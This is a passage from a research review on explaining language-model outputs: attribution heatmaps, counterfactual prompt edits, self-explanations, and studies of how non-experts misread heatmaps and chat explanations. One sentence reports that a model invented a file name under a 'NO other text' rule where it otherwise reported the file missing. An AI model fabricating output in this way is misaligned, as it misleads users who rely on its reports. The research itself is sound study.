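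A user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 replies.

When the agent then renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and left the calculation alone, the error occurred in 1 of 30 replies, down from 26. That drop is far too large to be chance. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Programmers can act on this result by avoiding misleading parameter names, which can confuse the model as well as people.

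Other causes were closer to the problems product teams have with prompts. One model invented a file name because its instructions required it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing. The more thorough kind of investigation cost about $1.90 in Claude calls, plus the cost of running the model under study.

Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test three tools that read a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that a particular edit would change a behaviour. It always saw the prompt and the reply, and in some runs could also use one of the tools up to five times. The correct answers came from the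 experiments, where an edit counted as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less.

None of the tools improved the predictions. Across 1,294 predictions about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 without a tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one. On this scale, 0.5 is what guessing would score, and 1 means every effective edit got a higher probability than every ineffective one. The tools did not help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions about Gemma, the natural-language autoencoder lowered its score from 0.793 to 0.654.

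The tools often described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 3 of 479 effective edits. In one failure, a user asked about the goals of streamers on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that the default setting was irrelevant. Without the descriptions, it had correctly identified the source of "xqc".

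CHIVE did not test input attribution. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that intervene on the prompt or the activations, because a predictor that can change the prompt can run the experiment it is supposed to predict. That rule would exclude occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which all run the model on altered inputs. It would allow gradient methods, but nobody has tried them in this test. The result is still a reason for caution about heatmaps, since a heatmap also highlights part of the prompt without showing what would happen if that part changed.

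### Asking the model why

The easiest alternative to all these methods is to ask the model to explain its answer. These self-explanations are much easier to read than a heatmap, but they may not describe what the model relied on. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that their faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and concluded that people could not generally trust them. Explanations, like answers, can also vary between runs on the same input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026), so a single explanation is weak evidence of what the model relied on, even for that input.

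Later evidence on prediction is more favourable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions asked for yes-or-no judgements about matters such as heart disease, employees who might resign and moral dilemmas, and the two questions in a pair differed in one or two details. Five other models predicted each model's second answer, with and without its explanation of the first. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

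normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle was easy to understand, but it wrongly predicted that the model would let the car continue.

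The predictors in that study were all language models. People benefited much less in a study by Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge, and asked them to predict how it would answer a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
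|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Accuracy rose by about 15 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose much more. Some of that may have come from considering the same question a second time, but the explanations gave people little reason to be so much more confident. The data scientists who trusted charts they had misread were also overconfident.

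Participants' notes suggest that an explanation helps when it contains a criterion that fits the new question. One participant read that American schools offer free or reduced-price lunches to eligible students, and applied this to a question about whether students were guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous, and replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one.

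Explanations helped language models more than people when the models acted as the predictors in Hong and Roth's wider tests. On average, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. A developer who uses a language model to evaluate explanations could therefore greatly overestimate their value to users. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

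It is also unclear whether a model has any special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped predictors more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, and they suggest that models have some access to their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues tested for such an advantage by training two small models to predict the effects of prompt edits, each on equal amounts of data about itself and about the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The models and tasks in the two studies differed too much for one result to refute the other, but a model's fluent explanation of its own behaviour does not prove that it has self-knowledge.

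### What each method costs and establishes

A practitioner who wants to understand a single output can use attribution, ask the model or edit the input.

| Method | Cost | Access | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | One forward and one backward pass; usually 20 to 300 for integrated gradients | The model's internal calculations | How the output responds to changes in the embeddings, or how the method divides a difference from the baseline |
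| Perturbation attribution | From one run per segment to thousands of runs | Output scores, or many repeated replies | The effects of the removals that the method tried, combined into one score per segment |
| Self-explanation | One more question | Ordinary use of the model | What the model writes about its answer, which may or may not be true |
| Counterfactual edit | Two runs for a classifier; perhaps 60 replies for a generative model | The ability to change the input and rerun the model | The effect of that edit on that input |

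*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes gradient methods as nearly impossible to use on many LLMs because the models are very large and their owners keep them private.

Asking a model to explain its answer can also make the answer less accurate, according to studies cited in *From Plausible to Actionable*. A team can avoid this by asking for the explanation in a separate message, after the model has answered.

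A counterfactual edit gives the strongest evidence and needs the least specialised access, but a single edit may not be enough. CHIVE needed several edits to show that the error in randomNum came from names that suggested a range, rather than from "max" and "min" in particular. Replacing them with "upper" and "lower" would have left the error in place, and a developer who stopped there might have decided that the names were irrelevant.

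### Attribution as a way to choose what to test

Defenders of attribution can accept nearly all of this if they treat the scores as a heuristic, as Tenney and colleagues do. They would then use a heatmap only to choose which edit to try first, and would rely on the result of that edit as evidence.

The planted-word tests support this defence when the method suits the model. Bastings and colleagues measured how far down the ranking a developer would have to read to find every planted token. For BERT and the Wikipedia comments, the gradient norm put them within the top one or two places on average. For the LSTM, a developer looking for a token that depended on another would have had to read to 26th place. Tan and colleagues' experiment also supports the defence, because masking only one or two of the highest-scoring tokens was usually enough to change a model's choice of word.

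A good shortlist saves the most work on long prompts. Suppose a prompt has 200 sentences and the developer collects 30 replies to each version. Deleting every sentence in turn would take 6,030 replies, while testing only the five highest-scoring sentences would take 180, with both totals including 30 replies to the original prompt. For a four-sentence message to the help desk's classifier, the developer might as well delete each sentence in turn and skip the heatmap.

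The strongest objection is that people or language models might come up with the same ideas unaided. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without mentioning the published cause, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three answers at least 60% of the time. The test covered four cases and an activation tool, so it doesn't settle whether heatmaps suggest anything new. Attribution may be more useful for causes that people overlook, such as the help desk's footer.

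None of these experiments compared how many edits developers need to find a cause with and without a heatmap, which is the evidence most needed to defend using heatmaps as shortlists. A heatmap could even slow developers down if they keep testing highlighted passages while the cause lies elsewhere. Developers who use one as a shortlist should also try editing a few passages with low scores, starting with the standard lines that people have stopped reading.

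## Why are attributions hard for non-experts to use?

A developer can treat a heatmap as a list of things to test, but support agents and customers usually can't rerun the model, so they have to rely on the heatmap alone. In the 2026 survey, 44.1% of practitioners had found it hard to understand the results of their explanation method or to explain them to end users.

### One heatmap, five difficulties

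In an invented example, a customer who runs a company's software on a server writes to its help desk, "The update froze again. I had to kill the orphaned child process by hand. Please fix this." The help desk's abuse filter holds every message that scores above 0.70, and this one scores 0.84. A new support agent who has never managed a server opens the message and sees an occlusion heatmap, with words that raised the abuse score in red and words that lowered it in blue.

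| Word removed | Abuse score without it | Word's attribution score | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" | 0.54 | +0.30 | Dark red |
| "child" | 0.62 | +0.22 | Red |
| "orphaned" | 0.76 | +0.08 | Pale red |
| "process" | 0.95 | −0.11 | Pale blue |

No other word changes the score by more than 0.02.

To read the display, the agent first has to know that red and blue mean opposite things and that a deeper colour means a larger effect. "Orphaned" has twice as many letters as "kill", so its patch of colour is twice as wide, which may make the word look more important than it is.

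The agent could not work out what the scores mean from the numbers alone. A score of +0.30 for "kill" means that the abuse score falls by 0.30 when the tool deletes the word. The agent could misread it as a 30% chance that the word is abusive, or as 30% of the reason for the decision. The four scores add up to 0.49, which has no particular meaning.

The agent may also infer a cause from the colours, such as that the filter treated "kill" as a threat. The heatmap shows only that deleting the word lowers the score, not why it does or what a different word would do. If the customer had written "terminate", the score might have been 0.81, still high enough for the filter to hold the message.

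One heatmap can't show how the filter usually treats the word "kill", but the agent may also assume from it that the filter holds every message containing the word. A complaint that an update "killed my battery" might score 0.20 and go through.

Finally, the agent may not know what the message is about. A process is a running program, a child process is one that another program started, and an orphaned process has outlived the program that started it. Killing a process means stopping it, which is routine on a server. To someone who doesn't know this, the red words look like good evidence that the filter was right. Dhaini and colleagues warn that people who lack knowledge of the subject may disregard explanations altogether.

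A better legend could help the agent understand the colours and numbers, but the agent would still not know what a child process is or how the filter treats other messages.

### Long words look more important

When an explanation shades words to show their importance, people's reading of the shading also depends on the words themselves. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) recruited 50 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in red as if to explain a model's judgement of whether the review was positive. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

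The researchers chose the shades at random, which was reasonable because they were studying how people read colours, regardless of what produced them. They then used a statistical model to separate the effect of colour from that of other features, such as word length, and to account for people who tended to give high or low ratings throughout.

They repeated the study in German, with a model that supposedly checked facts, and again in English with real integrated-gradients scores.

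| Study | Participants | Source of the colours | Features besides colour that affected ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reviews | 50 | Random | Word length, sentence length, order of the sentences, how positive or negative the word was, rank of its colour within the sentence |
| German fact checking | 25 | Random | Word length, sentence length, order of the sentences, position of the word, capital letters, grammatical role |
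| English reviews | 60 | Integrated gradients | Word length, how common the word was, rank of its colour within the sentence |

Of these features, only word length affected ratings in all three studies. In the first study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, then fell. The rise may be because longer words have a larger coloured area.

People also mixed their own opinions with what the colours showed. They rated strongly positive or negative words higher, probably because they would have used those words to judge the review themselves. One participant gave a red full stop a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they couldn't see why it would matter. The same habit could lead someone at the help desk to dismiss a correct highlight on the line "Sent via complaints form".

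Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in the third study. The first used data from the original study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words lighter or darker. Ratings no longer drifted as people worked through the sentences, but word length still distorted them, in a different way. The second replaced the shading with a bar chart that gave every word the same space, which removed the effect of word length. Neither correction removed most of the other effects.

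Colour intensity still affected ratings far more than anything else, so participants had not completely misread the heatmaps. There was also no correct rating to compare theirs with. The studies show that irrelevant features shift people's judgements, but not how often the shift would lead to a wrong decision.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) later found that a word's colour can affect how important people think its neighbours are. The study used ratings from 100 people who had read shaded sentences from Wikipedia. It found the word-length effect again, with both random colours and SHAP values. With random colours, a word's rating moved towards the importance of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase, such as "New York". If the words were unrelated, the rating moved away from the neighbour's importance.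 With SHAP values, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead, so designers can't correct for it with a simple rule. For phrases like "child process", a tool could avoid the problem by scoring the whole phrase as one segment.

### Adding a written explanation

If colours are hard to interpret, a tool could describe them in words. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that does this for analyses of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters. One page shows input attributions as a heatmap. A second compares OLMo-2's internal state on a prompt with its typical state on various kinds of task, and a third traces how information passes through the model's components. A larger model that can read images receives a picture of each display and a summary of the main data, then writes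 an explanation in English or German.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of LLMs, used all three pages of ELIA for about an hour. They rated the attribution page significantly lower than the other two. Its heatmap had a median rating of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest in the study. The heatmap is a grid of input tokens against output tokens, which is harder to read than a shaded sentence, so a simpler display might have done better. But the heatmap confused people even with a written explanation.

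The students also answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95% right on average, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the system made the analyses easier for people with less experience.

The ELIA study is weak evidence that written explanations make attributions usable by non-experts. Novices and experts differed by less than half a question out of nine, but almost everyone scored near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show. With only 18 participants, a correlation between experience and score had to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so experience may have mattered without the study detecting it. Nobody used ELIA without the written explanations, so the study can't show that they caused the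 high scores. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for context. Computer science students don't represent support agents or customers well.

### Checking the text against the scores

A written explanation can also be wrong about the heatmap it describes. ELIA checks for such errors automatically. The model that wrote the explanation lists its factual claims, and a program checks each one against the data. If a claim is too abstract for the program to check, the same model judges whether it is plausible. Eidt and Feldhus limit the risk of the model approving its own mistakes by giving it fixed rules and using the program where they can.

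| Attribution method | Claims that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 59 of 68 | 86.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 56 of 61 | 91.8% |
| Occlusion | 66 of 75 | 88.0% |

Overall, about one claim in nine failed. Explanations on the other two pages did better, with 91.7% to 100% of claims passing.

A claim can pass ELIA's check and still mislead. According to the text in one example, the word "The" was influential because it "set the formal tone and introduced the subject matter". ELIA marked this as verified because the word's average score was 0.16, above a threshold of 0.08. The score supports the claim that "The" had some influence under that attribution method, but not the claim about tone. A sentence like "The filter treated 'kill' as a threat" could pass in the same way, since "kill" has a high score. The agent would then see a guess about the cause marked as verified.

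The check compares the text with the attribution scores, not with the model's behaviour. If the scores are unfaithful, even an accurate and readable description of them will be unfaithful too. A model's explanation of its own answer can have the same problem.

### Explanations in a chat window

A chat could answer questions that a heatmap doesn't, such as what a score means or what would happen with another word. It could also make a weak explanation more convincing. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both possibilities with 306 people, more than three-quarters of whom had no background in machine learning. The explanations concerned tables of applicants' details, not text.

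Each person judged ten loan applications. They first decided on their own whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw a prediction from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. One group saw only the prediction. The other four could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and counterfactual changes. Of these four, one used a dashboard, one used a chat with set questions, and one used a similar chat that also prompted people to compare the explanations with their own reasons. The last could type anything to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which chose suitable explanations and described them.

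| How people received explanations | Kept their own correct answer when the system was wrong | Switched to the correct answer when the system was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Chat with set questions | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Chat that also raised their own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% |

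People given any kind of explanation were much less likely to keep a correct answer than people given none, and those with the GPT-4 chatbot gave up correct answers significantly more often than those with the dashboard. When asked to pick the three most important details, the chatbot group also matched the SHAP ranking significantly less well than the other groups with explanations. Yet they rated their explanations about as clear, complete and useful as those groups did.

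Overall accuracy hardly changed because the extra mistakes roughly cancelled out the extra corrections. Someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 70%, higher than any group's average. With explanations, people followed the system more often but were no better at telling when they should.

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning they thought they understood the system better than they did. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate fluent writing as the cause, because the GPT-4 group could also ask free-form questions and may have looked at different explanations. The researchers added that group after registering their plan for the study. The first column of the table is also based on few decisions, because the system was wrong about only three of the ten loans. The paper's abstract reports that chat led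 to better understanding than the dashboard, but the planned test found no significant difference.

*Show Me How* (2025), a study of a chatbot that discussed counterfactual explanations, raises the concern that novices rely on such explanations too much, while better-informed users were more cautious, though it did not measure over-reliance directly. The researchers recommend warning non-experts that the chatbot may make things up.

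Visible flaws may help people judge an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people's reliance on LLM answers depended on the explanations in them, inconsistencies in those explanations, and sources. A chatbot that describes a heatmap in smooth prose could hide flaws that would have warned the reader. If LIME and SHAP give "child" opposite signs, for example, the agent would be better off seeing the disagreement than reading a paragraph that resolves it without evidence. The chatbot could also show the scores it used so that a developer could check them.

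### From one prompt to a general conclusion

Non-experts may learn more if they can change something and watch what happens. The clearest recent evidence comes from a different technique. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a web tool that translates a model's intermediate values at each stage of the calculation into the words they most resemble. The user can then copy a value from one prompt's run into another's to see whether the output changes. In the main example, copying a value from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower makes the model place the Colosseum in Paris.

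Before building the tool, the researchers ran a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students used existing software that displayed the translated values as a heatmap. Ten of the 13 were "not at all" or "slightly" familiar with heatmaps, and several asked for a simpler, token-by-token display. Even highly educated users may therefore not know how to read a heatmap.

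Most students found something interesting but could not tell how general it was. One entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly partway through the calculation, though the model's final prediction was "co", probably the start of "copilot". The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions", which was sensible after only a few prompts. Another student made so many variants that they couldn't read all the graphs. Several wanted to intervene as well as observe, to test whether the model used the information on the screen.

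Lincroft and colleagues then compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. They randomly assigned 61 people without formal AI training to one tool or the other and gave them a 13-question test on how LLMs generate text. PatchLens users got 7.44 questions right on average, and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. PatchLens users may have learned less than Transformer Explainer users or about as much, but they are unlikely to have learned much more. Participants took no test beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group learned.

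Both groups felt about equally able to explain the material, with average self-ratings of 3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer. When self-ratings and accuracy are put on the same scale, PatchLens users rated themselves above their accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for Transformer Explainer users. The comparison is rough, because a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean that someone expects to get half the questions right. The result is consistent with the overconfidence of less experienced designers in the summariser exercise.

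The groups differed much more in what they did. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. Many borrowed the form of an example and changed its content. One example in the tutorial showed that a model has access only to what is in its prompt. The prompt claimed that the user had told the model their favourite colour earlier, and the model had to name the colour. One participant tried the same thing with a favourite kind of pet.

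This suggests a way to help the support agent, although nobody has tested it with attribution. The help desk could provide a box for editing a held message, with instructions to replace one red word, check whether the filter still holds the message, and then make the same replacement in five other messages. The agent would learn something about what caused the hold and how far that cause generalises, but would still need someone to explain what a child process is.

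### Developers who explain things to other developers

Some of the difficulty lies with the people who supply explanations. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) asked 194 graduate students to explain an imaginary medical device to the people who would use it. Most had already done internships, research or paid work in data science. The device graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), using a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Students had to write general information about the device and an explanation of a single diagnosis. They attended lectures and a lab session on explanation methods before the task, which took about eight hours.

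In the first experiment, 124 students received a policy to follow. Some got one sentence from the US government's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which asks for clear and accessible explanations, and others also got a detailed list of requirements. Some versions of the policy also gave a purpose, such as preserving people's dignity. Neither the level of detail nor the purpose made much difference. In the second experiment, the researchers gave 70 students the detailed requirements, named nurses and patients as the readers, and graded their work on whether it complied.

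Grading increased compliance with most requirements, but not by enough. Only 20% of students in the second experiment stated which personal data the device used, and 47.1% explained how to report misuse or harm. Across both experiments, only four explanations of a diagnosis met the required reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old.

| Problem | How common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Even an expert couldn't interpret it, or it was technically wrong | 7% of explanations of a diagnosis, 12% of general ones | SHAP values for the top row of pixels, printed as a list of numbers |
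| The reader needed to know machine learning | 88% of all explanations | Unexplained terms such as "kappa" and "confusion matrix" |
| Patients needed medical knowledge | 22% of explanations of a diagnosis | "Microaneurysms", without a definition |
| It ignored how people would use the device | 66% of all explanations | Nothing about what the patient should do next |

Grading clearly reduced only the last problem, mainly in the general information.

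Almost every explanation of a diagnosis in the first experiment included a picture of the eye with highlighted areas, usually from a ready-made tool such as LIME. Nearly half of these explanations did not describe what the highlighted areas meant. A patient who received an explanation without that description would have the same problem with the heatmap as the support agent, and would probably have more at stake.

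Many students in the first experiment believed they had complied with the policy when they plainly had not. They recognised that clear writing was hard, and some doubted it was their job. One wrote that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts".

Nahar and colleagues interviewed patients and medical professionals beforehand, but they judged the explanations themselves without showing them to patients or nurses. The students had no contact with patients or medical professionals, whereas a company might give its developers a designer or a doctor to consult. The results therefore apply best to teams that leave explanations to developers without that help. Such teams may be common, since few projects have a specialist in explaining AI to users.

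The best explanations of a diagnosis named the disease, described how it could affect the patient's sight and recommended seeing a specialist. The clinicians the researchers consulted wanted even less detail. The support agent may not need a heatmap either. A short note could say that the filter often wrongly flags server commands as threats, and that the agent should ask an engineer before rejecting a message they don't understand. Before writing it, somebody on the team would have to test the filter on a range of technical complaints.
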